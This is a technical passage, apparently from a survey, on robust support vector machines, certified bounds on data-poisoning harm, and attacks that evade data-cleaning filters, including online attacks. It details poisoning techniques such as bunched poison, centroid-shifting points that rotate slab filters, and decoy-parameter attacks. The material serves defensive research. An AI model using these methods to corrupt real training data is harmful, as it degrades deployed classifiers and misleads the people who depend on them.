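Choi and colleagues remove M and instead tie each flag zᵢ to the sign of the point's shortfall, sᵢ = 1 − yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩, which is positive when the point misses the margin. They require sᵢ ≥ 0 if zᵢ = 1, and sᵢ ≤ 0 if zᵢ = 0. Replacing the allowed combinations of s and z with their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them, gives no useful constraint, because the hull permits any shortfall with any fractional flag. A useful relaxation therefore has to treat the flags together with the quadratic term in the objective.

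They therefore study the set of all (s, z, t) that obey the sign rule and satisfy t ≥ (Σᵢ dᵢsᵢ)² for fixed weights dᵢ. The method is called "rank-one convexification" because the matrix that defines this square, ddᵀ, has rank one. *Rank-one Convexification for Sparse Regression* (Atamtürk and Gómez, 2025) had done the same for problems in which a flag of 0 forces a variable to be zero, rather than fixing its sign.

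Let q be the weighted sum Σᵢ dᵢsᵢ, and let q₊ and q₋ be its positive and negative parts, one of which is always zero. If all the weights are positive, the convex hull consists of the points with flags between 0 and 1 and

t ≥ q₊² / min(1, Σᵢ zᵢ) + q₋² / min(1, Σᵢ (1 − zᵢ)).

If every flag is 0, no shortfall is positive, so a positively weighted sum of shortfalls cannot be positive. The first denominator enforces this, because dividing a positive number by zero would make t infinite. If the flags are fractional and add up to 0.2, for example, the weighted sum can be positive, but t must be at least five times its square. The second term does the same for negative sums. No convex relaxation of this set can be tighter. For an SVM, the second denominator can be dropped, because incurring the penalty λ for a point that already has its margin never improves the training objective.

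### From points to features

The SVM objective does not contain these squares directly, so the inequality needs lifting. The direct approach introduces an n×n matrix for the products sᵢsⱼ. Choi and colleagues found that standard solvers on a laptop ran out of time or memory above about 200 points.

However, all the shortfalls depend on the same w, which has only p entries, one per feature. Lifting w instead gives a p×p matrix W that stands for wwᵀ, and every product sᵢsⱼ is then a linear expression in w and W. The simplest version, which Choi and colleagues call conic1, applies the inequality to one point at a time:

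minimise trace(W) + λ Σᵢ zᵢ, subject to W ⪰ wwᵀ, 0 ≤ zᵢ ≤ 1 and

1 − 2yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ + xᵢᵀWxᵢ ≥ (sᵢ)₊² / zᵢ for every point.

If W equals wwᵀ, the left side is sᵢ², so a point with a positive shortfall needs a flag of 1. A fractional flag requires a larger W, which raises the trace, whereas the big-M relaxation barely penalizes fractional flags. The second version, conic2, applies the inequality to every pair of points and needs a 3×3 matrix for each pair, or 4,950 matrices for 100 points.

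For the three-point example, conic1 gives a lower bound of about 2.57 with w ≈ 0.60, which classifies both clean points correctly. The 2006 relaxation with its diagonal constraint gives almost the same bound, 1.28, which is 2.56 on this scale. The advantage of conic1 is its smaller size, since W is a single number here while the older program needs a matrix with a row for every training point.

Inequalities on pairs of points tighten the bound. The clean point at x = 1 meets its margin only if w ≥ 1, and the poisoned point only if w ≤ −0.1, so at least one of them must miss. No single-point inequality captures this conflict. With weights of 10 and 1, the combined shortfall is 10(1 − w) + (1 + 10w) = 11 for every w, and the pair inequality then forces the two flags to add up to at least 1. The bound rises to exactly 3. Several values of w between 0 and 1 tie for the minimum, but adding the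 single-point inequalities leaves only w = 1.

### The equivalent loss function

The single-point program is equivalent to training with a particular loss, which Cepeda, Gómez and Han (2024), in *Robust Support Vector Machines via Conic Optimization*, derived first. For a shortfall s, this conic loss is

- 0 if s ≤ 0,
- 2√(λγ)s − γs² if s is between 0 and √(λ/γ),
- λ for any larger shortfall.

The penalty rises steeply at first and then levels off. With λ = γ = 1, a shortfall of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.75. Each point has its own γᵢ, and a larger γᵢ brings the curve closer to the 0–1 loss.

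The curve is not convex, but the strong convexity of ‖w‖² can compensate if Σᵢ γᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ ⪯ I. The semidefinite program in effect chooses the γᵢ within this limit that give the highest lower bound. The 2024 program has one more term than conic1, for points that meet their margin. The best flag for such a point is 0, which leaves the extra term with no effect, so the two programs should have the same optimal value.

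The limit on the γᵢ means that no single γᵢ‖xᵢ‖² can exceed 1, so the slope of a point's loss with respect to w is at most 2√λ, however far away the point lies. The hinge loss has a slope of λ‖xᵢ‖, which grows with distance, so a distant outlier loses most of its leverage under the new loss. But the limit also means that the values of γᵢ‖xᵢ‖² can add up to at most p. When there are many more points than features, most of the loss curves therefore have to be nearly straight over a long range, which should make the relaxation looser.

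### Tests of the lower bound

The tests of bound quality support this. For each instance, Choi and colleagues generated 100 points from two bell-shaped clusters whose centres were one unit apart, with or without outliers. They used a version of the problem that minimises ‖w‖² while allowing at most k points to miss the margin. The integer-programming solver was limited to ten minutes and 20 threads.

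With ten features and a standard deviation of 0.5 in each cluster, the solver finished 42 of the 43 instances for which it found any solution, while conic1's average bounds were 74–96% below the best solution. With 30 features, a standard deviation of 1 and k = 30, however, the solver's gap was 79.9% after the full ten minutes, compared with 40.0% for conic1 in 0.2 seconds and 14.5% for conic2 in 21 seconds. With 50 features, conic2 ran into numerical problems in most settings.

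### Tests with outliers and flipped labels

A relaxation can produce a good classifier even when its bound is loose, so Choi and colleagues also tested the relaxed w directly as a classifier. "Clustered" outliers made up about 10% of the data and were labelled positive, but formed a tight clump far behind the negative class. "Spread" outliers, also about 10%, were drawn around the same two centres as the classes, with ten times the standard deviation. The outliers contaminated both the training set and the validation set used to choose settings, but not the 100,000 test points. Each combination of settings was repeated 20 times, with 3 to 30 features.

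The table gives average test error with 100 training points, and the time to train with every candidate setting when there are ten features. SD is the standard deviation of each cluster.

| Method | No outliers, SD 0.5 | Clustered, SD 0.2 | Clustered, SD 0.5 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss | 17.9% | 9.2% | 27.5% | 0.7 s |
| 0–1 loss, integer program | 18.8% | 1.2% | 19.7% | 2,068 s |
| conic1 | 18.2% | 2.4% | 21.7% | 4 s |
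| conic2 | 18.7% | 1.9% | 20.8% | 523 s |
| Best possible classifier | 15.9% | 0.6% | 15.9% | – |

The hinge loss's average error of 9.2% combines good results in most runs with a few runs in which it got more than half the test points wrong. Spread outliers did much less damage, with errors of 19.9% for the hinge loss and 19.0% for conic1 at a standard deviation of 0.5. More data also helped the hinge loss. With 200 to 1,000 points and clustered outliers at a standard deviation of 0.2, its error was 2.1%, against 1.1% for conic1.

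Cepeda and colleagues had run the same design with their earlier program. With clustered outliers at a standard deviation of 0.2, its error averaged 1.2% over all training-set sizes, compared with about 1.4% for conic1. Since the two programs are equivalent, this difference probably comes from the solver or from ties between solutions.

Results on real data were much less clear. Both groups used five small public datasets, with 90 to 1,000 examples, and flipped each training and validation label with a fixed probability. These are the average test errors:

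| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss | 20.8% | 23.5% | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| conic1 | 22.7% | 23.9% | 25.6% | 30.1% |
| Earlier conic program | 22.6% | 23.5% | 25.2% | 29.0% |
| Hinge loss or conic1, chosen by validation | 20.6% | 23.1% | 24.7% | 30.1% |

None of these differences is large compared with the variation between random splits of the data. On the sonar dataset with 20% of labels flipped, conic1 had a higher error than the hinge loss (37.4% against 32.7%), but on the immunotherapy data its error was lower (24.3% against 28.6%). Choi and colleagues recommend conic1 as a complement to the ordinary SVM rather than a replacement.

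The reformulation makes larger training sets practical. With 1,000 points and 30 features, 100 training runs took 138 seconds with conic1, 3.4 with the hinge loss and 167 with the earlier program. The time rises roughly in proportion to the number of points but much faster with the number of features, so training a spam filter on thousands of word counts would be impractical. The kernel version that Cepeda and colleagues describe again needs an n×n matrix.

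### What this offers against an attacker

The clump of mislabelled outliers resembles a crude poisoning attack, and resisting it is an improvement on the hinge loss. But an attacker who knows the method would choose where to place the clump and which labels to flip, whereas here the clump's position did not depend on the defence and the labels were flipped at random.

The earlier example with ten clean points at 1 and −1 suggests how the choice would change. The bad point at x = 12 that reversed the ordinary SVM leaves conic1 at about 0.97. Reversing conic1's classifier would take 75 copies of that point, but only ten bad points at x = 2/3, inside the range of the clean data. As with the robust hinge loss, poison close to the clean data is more dangerous. Needing ten bad points against ten clean ones is still a strong result, but the clean classes here are perfectly separated. Where classes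 overlap, fewer bad points would probably be enough.

An attacker with access to the validation set could also exploit the use of validation to choose a method. On the breast cancer data with 30% of labels flipped at random, choosing between the hinge loss and conic1 by validation gave an error of 20.4%, worse than always using the hinge loss (19.4%) or always using conic1 (18.5%). Deliberate changes to the validation labels could presumably lead to the weaker method being chosen more often.

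Like the 2006 program, conic1 bounds only the training objective for one dataset, so it gives no certificate. Work published in 2026 has not closed this gap. *Convexification of Mixed-Integer Quadratic Optimization via Decision Diagrams* (Choi, Fattahi and colleagues, 2026) computes exact convex hulls of manageable size for several families of quadratic problems. Its flags force variables to zero, as in sparse regression, and do not track signs, so adapting the result to SVMs would take further work. *Robust Support Vector Machines under Label Noise* (Ahmadi and Fallahi, 2026) offers a new integer program as an alternative to models that rely on M, but it also assumes random label flips. Others accept a non-convex problem and look for good local solutions. *Newton Method for Soft Quadratic Surface Support Vector Machine with 0-1 Loss* (2026) proves fast convergence only near a solution. *Robust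 and sparse support vector machine via hybrid truncated loss* (2026) reports higher accuracy than a 0–1 loss SVM on two datasets with injected label noise, but again does not consider an attacker who adapts to the defence.

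## Bounding the harm of every attack on an SVM with data cleaning

Filtering out suspicious points before training is a common defence against poisoning, but testing it against known attacks doesn't show how well it will work against new ones. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) computes an approximate upper limit on the loss that any attack of a given size can cause, for a given dataset and filter. The same calculation produces an attack, so the defender can compare the limit with damage that is known to be possible. The calculation uses semidefinite programming when the attacker can corrupt the filter as well as the classifier.

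### The game and the filters

The defender starts with n clean examples. The attacker sees them, knows the defender's whole procedure, and adds εn examples with any features and labels to raise the average loss on new data. With ε = 0.3, the attacker adds 30 examples for every 100 clean ones. The attacker cannot change or remove clean examples, and adds all the poison at once. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) deals with attackers who react while the model is learning.

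The defender discards every point outside a feasible set F and trains a linear SVM on the rest. Steinhardt and colleagues study two filters, both based on the centroids c₊ and c₋, which are the average feature vectors of the two classes:

- The sphere filter keeps a point x with label y if its distance from its own class's centroid, ‖x − c_y‖, is at most r_y.
- The slab filter considers only the direction that joins the two centroids. It keeps the point if |⟨x − c_y, c_y − c₋y⟩| is at most s_y, where c₋y is the other class's centroid.

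The slab filter is useful because in high dimensions a point can be at an ordinary distance from its class centroid and still lie deep inside the other class. The researchers set the thresholds at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so the filters also remove a good deal of clean data.

An oracle filter uses the true centroids, which real defenders don't know. It serves as a best case for the defender, because if an attack gets past it, a practical version of the same filter is unlikely to stop that attack. A data-dependent filter computes the centroids from the training set, including the poisoned points.

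### From test loss to the minimax loss

Computing the worst possible test loss directly would mean retraining the SVM for every candidate attack. Steinhardt and colleagues replace it with something easier, using three approximations:

- They use the average loss on the clean training data in place of the test loss.
- They add the loss on the poisoned points that survive the filter.
- They assume that the defender trains on all the clean data, including the clean points that the filter would discard.

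The result is the minimax loss M (unrelated to the matrix M used for lifting flags). If L(w; S) is the total hinge loss of the weights w on a set of points S, D is the clean data and P is the poison, then

M = maximum over P inside F of the minimum over w of (1/n)[L(w; D) + L(w; P)].

The hinge loss is never smaller than the classification error, so an upper bound on the average hinge loss also bounds the error rate.

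Replacing test loss with training loss is reasonable if the defender restricts the weights. If w has length at most ρ and every feature vector has length at most R, then by a standard result the two losses differ by at most ρR(√(4/n) + √(log(1/δ)/2n)) with probability 1 − δ. For the 13,007 training images in one of the datasets and δ = 5%, this bound is about 0.028ρR. A point can have a margin of 1 only if ρR is at least 1, so the bound is at least 0.028 and could be several times larger. The published limits on the harm do not include this difference between the losses.

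Adding the poisoned points' loss always keeps the limit valid, because losses are never negative, but it can make the limit very loose. Take the earlier example with five clean points at x = 1 labelled +1 and five at x = −1 labelled −1, and let the attacker add three points. A sphere filter with radius 3 around the true centroids allows a point labelled −1 to go as far as x = 2. Three points there leave the SVM at w = 1, so it classifies every clean point correctly with zero loss. But each poisoned point has a loss of 3, which makes M equal to 0.9. This limits the error rate on the clean points only to 90%, although the actual rate is zero.

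The assumption about clean data can make M understate the harm of an attack. The real defender fits the SVM without the discarded clean points, so its loss on the full set can be higher than the minimum that M uses. Steinhardt and colleagues expect the effect to be small if the filter is not too aggressive. Discarding points beyond the 70th percentile is arguably fairly aggressive, though the missing points may make little difference when the classes are well separated.

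### One algorithm for a limit and an attack

In the definition of M, the attacker chooses the poison first and the defender then picks the best weights for it. Reversing the order lets the attacker see the weights before choosing, which can only help the attacker, so the new value is at least M. It is also much easier to compute. Against fixed weights, the attacker gains nothing by spreading the poison out and can put every point where the loss is highest. For any weights w at all,

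M ≤ U(w) = (1/n)L(w; D) + ε · (the largest hinge loss of any point in F).

U is convex in w for any F, because it is a sum of convex functions plus a maximum of convex functions. For an SVM, the point with the largest loss is the one with the smallest y⟨w, x⟩. Finding it means minimising a linear function over the intersection of the sphere and the slab, once for each label.

The algorithm runs for εn rounds. In each round it finds the allowed point with the highest loss under the current weights, records U(w), and adds the point to the attack. It then takes a gradient step on the weights to lower the clean loss plus ε times the new point's loss, and shrinks the weights if their length exceeds ρ. The lowest recorded U(w) is an upper limit on M. The loss after retraining on the clean data plus the collected points is a lower limit on M.

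In the example with three added points, the algorithm starts at w = 0 with a step size of 1. All points tie for the largest loss there, so it can pick any of them, and here it picks x = 2 with label −1. The clean data pull w up at a rate of 1 and the poison pulls it down at 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so w rises by 0.4 per round. The limits recorded over the three rounds are 1.3, 1.14 and 0.98, and the attack is three copies of the point at x = 2. Retraining with this attack gives a loss of 0.9, so M lies between 0.9 and 0.98.

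Steinhardt and colleagues prove that this gap shrinks, using the idea of regret from online learning. In each round the algorithm incurs the clean loss plus ε times the loss on the worst point for its current weights, which is exactly U(w). Regret is the total over all T = εn rounds, minus the total that the best single choice of w would have incurred on the same points. Dividing by T turns the first total into the average of the recorded limits, which is at least as large as the lowest of them. In the other total, each collected point now has weight ε/T = 1/n, the same as a clean point, so it becomes the loss after retraining on the poisoned data. Therefore

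lowest U − loss achieved by the attack ≤ regret / T.

In the example, the average limit is 1.14 and the attack achieves 0.9, so the average regret is 0.24. The actual gap is 0.08, well below that. With a suitable step size, the average regret falls at least as fast as 1/√T, so four times as many rounds halve the guaranteed gap. When the length limit on w is what restrains the weights, the average regret can fall faster, at about log(T)/T. Small attacks on small datasets allow few rounds, so the guarantee is weak for them. A defender who wants only the upper limit can run more rounds, since U(w) is valid for any w.

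### Results with oracle filters

Steinhardt and colleagues first applied both filters, with true centroids, to two image datasets. MNIST-1-7 contains 784-pixel images of handwritten 1s and 7s. Dogfish has 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish, each represented by 2,048 features from a pretrained neural network. With 30% poison, the certified limit on the error was 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish, subject to the approximations above. The highest test error in any attack they ran was 4%.

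The limits are close to the real damage here because the trained SVM fitted the poison almost perfectly, except when there was very little of it. The poison's own loss therefore contributes little to M, unlike in the three-point attack above. The algorithm's attack also did more damage than two older attacks. Copying clean points with flipped labels was too weak, and Biggio and colleagues' 2012 method of gradient ascent on the test loss seemed to get stuck at local maxima. Most of the new attack's points clustered at one place on the edge of the feasible set.

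Text was much harder to defend. The IMDB dataset has 25,000 film reviews and 89,527 distinct words. Each feature is a word count, so a valid attack point must consist of whole numbers. Dropping that requirement still gives a valid upper limit on the harm, because it only allows the attacker more options. Building a real attack requires solving an integer program, which was too large for IMDB, so the researchers randomly rounded fractional solutions instead. Adding 3% poison (750 reviews) this way raised the test error from 12% to 23% with the oracle filters in place. On both IMDB and Enron, a set of 4,137 emails for spam filtering, the upper limit was far above the harm the attacks did, so the worst possible attack could be considerably stronger.

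The researchers attribute this to the many irrelevant features in text, which enlarge the region that the filters allow without moving the classes further apart. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) made this more precise by evaluating a bound like U at the classifier trained on clean data. The bound is that classifier's clean loss plus ε times the loss of a point as far on the wrong side as the allowed region permits. This suggests comparing the distance between the classes with the width of the allowed region, both measured along the classifier's weight vector.

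For linear SVMs without a filter, that ratio was 0.23 on MNIST-1-7, 0.05 on Dogfish and 0.01 on Enron. With 3% poison, the strongest of several attacks raised the error by 2.4, 7.9 and 31.9 percentage points respectively. Adding sphere and slab filters on Enron raised the ratio to 0.11, but the attack still took the error from 3.2% to 28.8%, versus 34.8% without them. The filters shrank the allowed region a lot but reduced the damage only a little. This may be partly because the Enron classes also overlap heavily along that direction, which no filter of this type changes. Suya and colleagues describe the link between their measures and vulnerability as a correlation.

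### When the poison moves the filter

A real defender has to estimate the centroids from data that includes the attacker's points. In the ten-point example, the true centroid of the negative class is −1, so with a radius of 3, a point labelled −1 can be as far out as x = 2. Three such points pull the weight down with a combined strength of 6, against 10 for the clean points, and do not change the classifier.

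Suppose instead that the filter uses the average of all points labelled −1. Three poisoned points placed together at x = 3.8 move that average to 0.8, so they are exactly 3 away from it and pass the filter. A single poisoned point could pass only up to x = 2.6, because it would move the average less. The three points pull with a combined strength of 11.4, and with β = 1 the SVM ends up at w ≈ −0.26 and misclassifies all ten clean points.

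The upper limit for such filters has the same form as before, but the attacker now has to choose all the poison jointly, because each point affects which others are allowed. To simplify this, Steinhardt and colleagues let the attacker choose any probability distribution over points, not just εn equally weighted ones. The limit stays valid because this only gives the attacker more options. For a fixed w, the task is then to find the distribution with the highest average hinge loss among those whose points all pass the filter, after accounting for how the distribution itself shifts the filter.

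Four points are enough to represent the best such distribution. An attack point is active if its margin is below 1, which gives it a positive loss, and inactive otherwise. If a class contains two active points, the attacker can replace them with their weighted average without changing the centroid or the average loss. The loss stays the same because the hinge loss is linear for margins below 1. The new point also passes the filter, since the sphere and slab are convex once the centroids are fixed. Inactive points can be merged in the same way, since they all have zero loss. This leaves at most one active and one inactive point in each of the two classes. Merging an active point with an inactive one could lower the average loss, because the hinge loss bends at a margin of 1. The inactive points can still help the attacker by moving a centroid.

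### A semidefinite program on seven vectors

Let the active and inactive points of class y be a_y and b_y, with weights π(a_y) and π(b_y), so that the four weights add up to 1. If p_y is the class's share of the clean data, its shifted centroid is

ĉ_y = [p_y c_y + επ(a_y) a_y + επ(b_y) b_y] / [p_y + επ(a_y) + επ(b_y)].

(The formula in the paper's appendix lacks the factor ε, which it needs if the weights add up to 1.) For fixed weights, each shifted centroid is a fixed combination of a clean centroid and two attack points. The problem then involves only seven vectors: the four attack points, the two clean centroids and w.

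The filter's conditions contain products of unknown vectors, such as ⟨a₊ − ĉ₊, ĉ₊ − ĉ₋⟩. Multiplied out, each is a sum of inner products between pairs of the seven vectors, with known coefficients. The objective is too:

π(a₊)(1 − ⟨w, a₊⟩) + π(a₋)(1 + ⟨w, a₋⟩).

Individual coordinates never appear, so the number of features makes no difference. Steinhardt and colleagues collect the inner products in a 7×7 Gram matrix G, whose entry in row i and column j is the inner product of vectors i and j. All the conditions are linear in G. Each attack point has a sphere condition, a slab condition, and a condition that puts its margin on the correct side of 1. Of the matrix's 28 distinct entries, six are known because they involve only the clean centroids and w, and the other 22 are the program's variables.

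A Gram matrix is always positive semidefinite, since zᵀGz is the squared length of the combination of the seven vectors with coefficients z. Conversely, every 7×7 positive semidefinite matrix is the Gram matrix of some seven vectors, provided the space has at least seven dimensions. When Xu and colleagues lifted their flags, they had to drop the requirement that the matrix come from a single vector, and this created their gap. Here the unknowns are vectors with many coordinates, so the semidefinite program needs no such relaxation and is exact for fixed weights. Unlike the 2006 program, it also doesn't grow with the training set.

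Because the program is exact, the attacker can turn its solution back into actual points. The attacker splits G into a 4×4 block G₁₁ for the attack points, a 3×3 block G₂₂ for the known vectors c₊, c₋ and w, and the blocks G₁₂ and G₂₁ between them. The part of each attack point that lies in the span of the known vectors has coefficients given by B = G₂₂⁻¹G₂₁, with a pseudoinverse if G₂₂ is not invertible. The remaining parts must have the Gram matrix G₁₁ − G₁₂G₂₂⁻¹G₂₁. This is a Schur complement, so it is positive semidefinite and can be written as AᵀA. To build these parts, the attacker takes four unit vectors perpendicular to each other and to the known vectors, and combines them using the columns of A as coefficients. Adding the two parts gives four points with the required inner products.

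Other poisoning problems have not reduced so neatly. In *Data Poisoning for Linear Models*, Narang, Sinha and colleagues consider ridge regression, which fits a line by least squares with a penalty on large weights, under an attacker who can shift the features of every training point. Solving for the best weights introduces the matrix XᵀX + λI, where X holds the shifted data. They set a matrix variable equal to this expression, then relax the equation to an inequality. The variable can then grow without limit, as in the 2006 SVM program without its diagonal constraint, so they have to add a penalty or explicit bounds. Solving a case with 100 points and ten features took about 20 seconds.

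### How far to trust the limit

The semidefinite program assumes that the four weights are known, but the attacker can choose them. Steinhardt and colleagues draw many sets of weights at random, solve the program for each, and keep the highest value. If none of the draws is close to the best choice, that value is too low and may not be a valid upper limit. The weights have only three degrees of freedom, so a large sample should come close. A proof would also need to bound how much the answer can change between the sampled weights.

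The limit and the attack are also no longer guaranteed to converge. That guarantee relied on averaging attacks, and here the average of two allowed attacks may not be allowed, because each attack passes only the filter that it has shifted. Letting the attacker move second still gives a value of at least M, so this problem can make the limit loose but not invalid. To get an actual attack, the researchers sample εn points from the distribution found in each round and keep the most damaging set.

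With 30% poison, the best attack on MNIST-1-7 raised the test error from 1% to 40%, even though the certified limit for the oracle version of the same filters was 7%. On Dogfish, the best attack raised the error from 1% to 22%. Almost all the poison in the MNIST attack sat at one location. This poison moved its class's centroid far enough to rotate the slab, which let points well outside the original feasible set pass, and the sphere filter did not stop them.

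These attacks ignore the limits on pixel values, so some of the poison may not be valid images. They also add a very large amount of poison, about 3,900 images to 13,007. With 5% poison or less, the computed upper bound on the MNIST-1-7 training loss was at most 0.12, and the researchers still consider both image datasets safe against that much poison.

The calculation requires the clean data, which a defender under attack does not have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore present it as a way to assess a defence at the design stage, on datasets known to be clean, and not as a guarantee for a deployed system. The calculation also requires a convex loss, because otherwise the attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum.

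### Later attacks on sanitization

*Stronger data poisoning attacks break data sanitization defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2021) extended the attacks to five filters. Two were the sphere and slab filters, and the other three removed points with a high loss under a model trained on all the data, points far from their five nearest neighbours, and points that did not fit the main directions of variation in the data. Each filter was fitted to the poisoned training set and discarded 5% of each class. The attackers could add at most 3% poison and did not know which filter they would face.

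One set of poisoned points raised the test error on Enron from 3% to 24%, and another raised it on IMDB from 12% to 29%, whichever of the five filters the defender used. Older attacks, which were not designed to evade the filters, failed against them.

Part of the solution was to bunch the poisoned points together. A point far from all clean data has close neighbours if the attacker puts several copies there, and fitting a group of points reduces a model's training loss more than fitting a single one. Koh and colleagues prove that bunching does not weaken an attack on a two-class SVM when the feasible set is fixed and convex, because one location per class can reproduce the effect of any attack. Bunching alone would probably not defeat DBSCAN, the filter that did best in the tests by Ding and colleagues, because it discards small separate clusters. Koh and colleagues did not test DBSCAN.

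The attack from 2017 needed a further change. Against the filter that removes high-loss points, it raised the error on Enron only to 10%. The algorithm maximises the loss on clean and poisoned data together, and when little of the data is poisoned, it may choose points that the SVM never fits. Such points add to M without doing harm, as in the example where M was 0.9 and the classifier made no mistakes. Their high loss also makes them easy for the filter to find.

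Koh and colleagues solved this with decoy parameters, which are weights with a high test error but a fairly low training loss. Their improved min-max attack uses only points with a low loss under the decoy. Their KKT attack, named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for an optimum, searches directly for poison that would make training produce the decoy. The third attack, the influence attack, is a version of gradient ascent on the test loss with bunched points. The table gives their results on Enron with 3% poison. In the middle column, the attacker had to optimise against the clean training data instead of the test set.

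| Attack | Test error, test set known | Test error, test set unknown | Time to reach 17% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 10.9% | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.6% | 16.5% | 27 seconds |
| Improved min-max | 23.7% | 19.0% | 28 minutes |

The attacks were less reliable when the attacker was wrong about how the defender would train. If the defender used a different loss function or stopped training after one pass through the data, the high-loss filter removed much of the damage, but the other filters did not. Stronger regularisation, meaning a heavier penalty on large weights, generally made the damage worse under the sphere filter. The SVM then had more trouble fitting both the clean data and the poison. This is a problem for the certificates, which rely on restricting the weights to keep test loss close to training loss.

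These results are consistent with the 2017 limits. The attacks by Koh and colleagues were more effective on Enron and IMDB, where the earlier method had given no useful certificate, than on MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish, where it had. The earlier limits do not carry over directly, though, because the 2017 filters were much stricter and used the true centroids, and the later attackers knew the test set. A certificate applies to one filter with one set of thresholds, so a defender who loosens the filter to keep more clean data has to compute a new certificate.

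The later work also gives a rare direct comparison between the semidefinite program and gradient methods. With 30% poison on MNIST-1-7, the influence attack raised the error by 1.1 percentage points when it treated the filter as fixed, and by 7.5 points when it repeatedly updated the filter. The attack from the semidefinite program had raised it by 39 points. Koh and colleagues say that their own poor tuning could explain the difference, or that gradient methods may be weak when there is so much poison. A defender who had tested only the gradient attack would have greatly overestimated the filter's safety.

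One response is to compute the centroids from a small set of trusted examples, which would bring a real filter closer to the oracle. But an attacker who gets poison into that set would do more harm than before. Koh and colleagues leave open whether a small trusted set can stop attackers without rejecting unusual clean data, whether the certificates can cover the other three filters, and whether decoy parameters could tighten the upper limits as well as strengthen the attacks.

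## Bounding the harm to an SVM that learns online

The certificates so far assume that the attacker adds all the poison before training starts. Many systems keep learning from new data, such as user feedback, and an attacker who can watch the model change can choose each bad example in response. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) found that attacks designed for this setting did significantly more damage than attacks that ignored the order of the data. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) treated the attack as a control problem and showed that an attacker could get near-optimal results without knowing what data would come next.

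Attacks like these give only lower bounds on the possible harm. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, by Bose, Lessard, Fazel and Dvijotham, appears to give the first upper bounds.

### Learning as a Markov decision process

At each step, the learner receives one data point z and updates its parameters θ. The point comes from the attacker with probability ε and from a fixed clean distribution otherwise. The attacker sees the whole history of the model and can pick any point in an allowed set, but can't choose when to act. This setup fits a population of users in which a fixed share is malicious, but not an attacker who floods the system at a chosen moment.

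The next parameters depend only on the current ones and the new point, so the attacker's problem is a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions. In this model, the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state, and each state has a reward. Here the state is the parameters θ, the action is the poisoned point, and the reward is the harm ℓ(θ), for example the model's loss on clean data. The attacker tries to maximize the long-run average reward.

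One can search over long-run joint distributions of parameters and poisoned points instead of over strategies. The average reward is linear in this distribution. The distribution must be stationary, meaning that one more step of learning leaves the distribution of parameters unchanged. Stationarity gives one linear equation for every possible θ, so the search is a linear program of infinite size.

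Its dual has a multiplier for each equation, which amounts to a function λ(θ) (unrelated to the penalty λ used for the 0–1 loss). Theorem 1 states that for any such function,

average harm ≤ maximum over θ and z of ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ),

where θ′ is the parameter vector after the next step and z is the attacker's choice if that step is poisoned. This is weak duality, and the reason is simple. In a stationary state λ(θ′) and λ(θ) have the same average, so adding their difference doesn't change the average harm, and an average can't exceed a maximum.

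Setting λ = 0 gives a valid but useless bound: the largest loss that any parameters could have. A good λ is high at parameters from which the attacker can do a lot of harm later. Under some technical conditions, the best λ gives exactly the worst-case harm. The theorem holds for any update rule, including one for a neural network, but using it requires finding a good λ and computing the maximum.

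### Estimating an average by hand

The simplest case is a learner that estimates the mean of a stream of numbers. Suppose the clean data have mean 0 and variance 1, the learning rate η is 0.1, and 10% of points are poisoned. A poisoned value v must lie between −2 and 2. After each point z, the learner updates its estimate θ to θ′ = 0.9θ + 0.1z. The harm is the squared error θ².

With λ(θ) = aθ², the expression to maximise is

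(1 − 0.19a)θ² + 0.018aθv + 0.001av² + 0.009a.

If a is 5.26 or less, this grows without limit in θ, so it gives no bound. With a = 10, the maximum is 0.166, at v = 2 and θ = 0.2. With a = 7, the maximum is 0.139, which is about the best bound a quadratic λ can give.

Without an attacker, the average squared error is 0.053. An attacker who fixes every poisoned value in advance can do no better than using 2 every time, which raises the error to 0.106. A dynamic attacker pushes the estimate further from zero, on whichever side it is already on, and by a rough calculation this raises the error to between 0.12 and 0.13. So reacting to the model helps the attacker, and the certificate is only slightly above the true worst case.

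In higher dimensions, trying values of a is impractical, and this is where semidefinite programming comes in. Attach a multiplier ν ≥ 0 to the constraint v² ≤ 4. The bound becomes 4ν + 0.009a, provided that the matrix with diagonal entries 0.19a − 1 and ν − 0.001a and off-diagonal entry −0.009a is positive semidefinite. Minimising the bound over a and ν is a semidefinite program. For d-dimensional data, a becomes a d×d matrix and the constraint involves a 2d×2d matrix. (The published theorem has −ν where it needs +ν, which would rule out every choice of a.)

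A lower learning rate reduces the bound. The bound is 0.052 at η = 0.01 and approaches 0.04 as η goes to zero, which is the squared error from the attacker shifting the overall average by 0.2. However, a slow learner takes longer to reach a good estimate, and a long-run average does not measure that delay.

To defend mean estimation, Bose and colleagues propose adding random noise to each update, with a shape chosen to minimise the clean loss plus a multiple of the certificate. They report that this significantly outperformed training without a defence in a 20-dimensional test on 50 random distributions. That result is hard to reconcile with their theorem. Noise of variance S adds aη²S to the bound, and a must be positive, so the minimisation should always choose no noise. Their formula for the clean loss also omits the randomness of the data, and gives 0 instead of 0.053 in the example above.

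### Four steps for the hinge loss

For classification, Bose and colleagues write z for the feature vector times its label, so that a point's margin is ⟨θ, z⟩, and they require every z to have length at most 1. The learner takes gradient steps on the hinge loss plus (σ/2)‖θ‖²:

θ′ = (1 − ση)θ + ηz if ⟨θ, z⟩ ≤ 1, and θ′ = (1 − ση)θ otherwise.

The learner is a linear SVM trained on one example at a time. The harm is the average hinge loss on clean data, and λ is again quadratic. A quadratic λ may be too simple to give the exact worst case, and the "if" in the update also makes the maximum hard to compute. Theorem 3 bounds that maximum in four steps.

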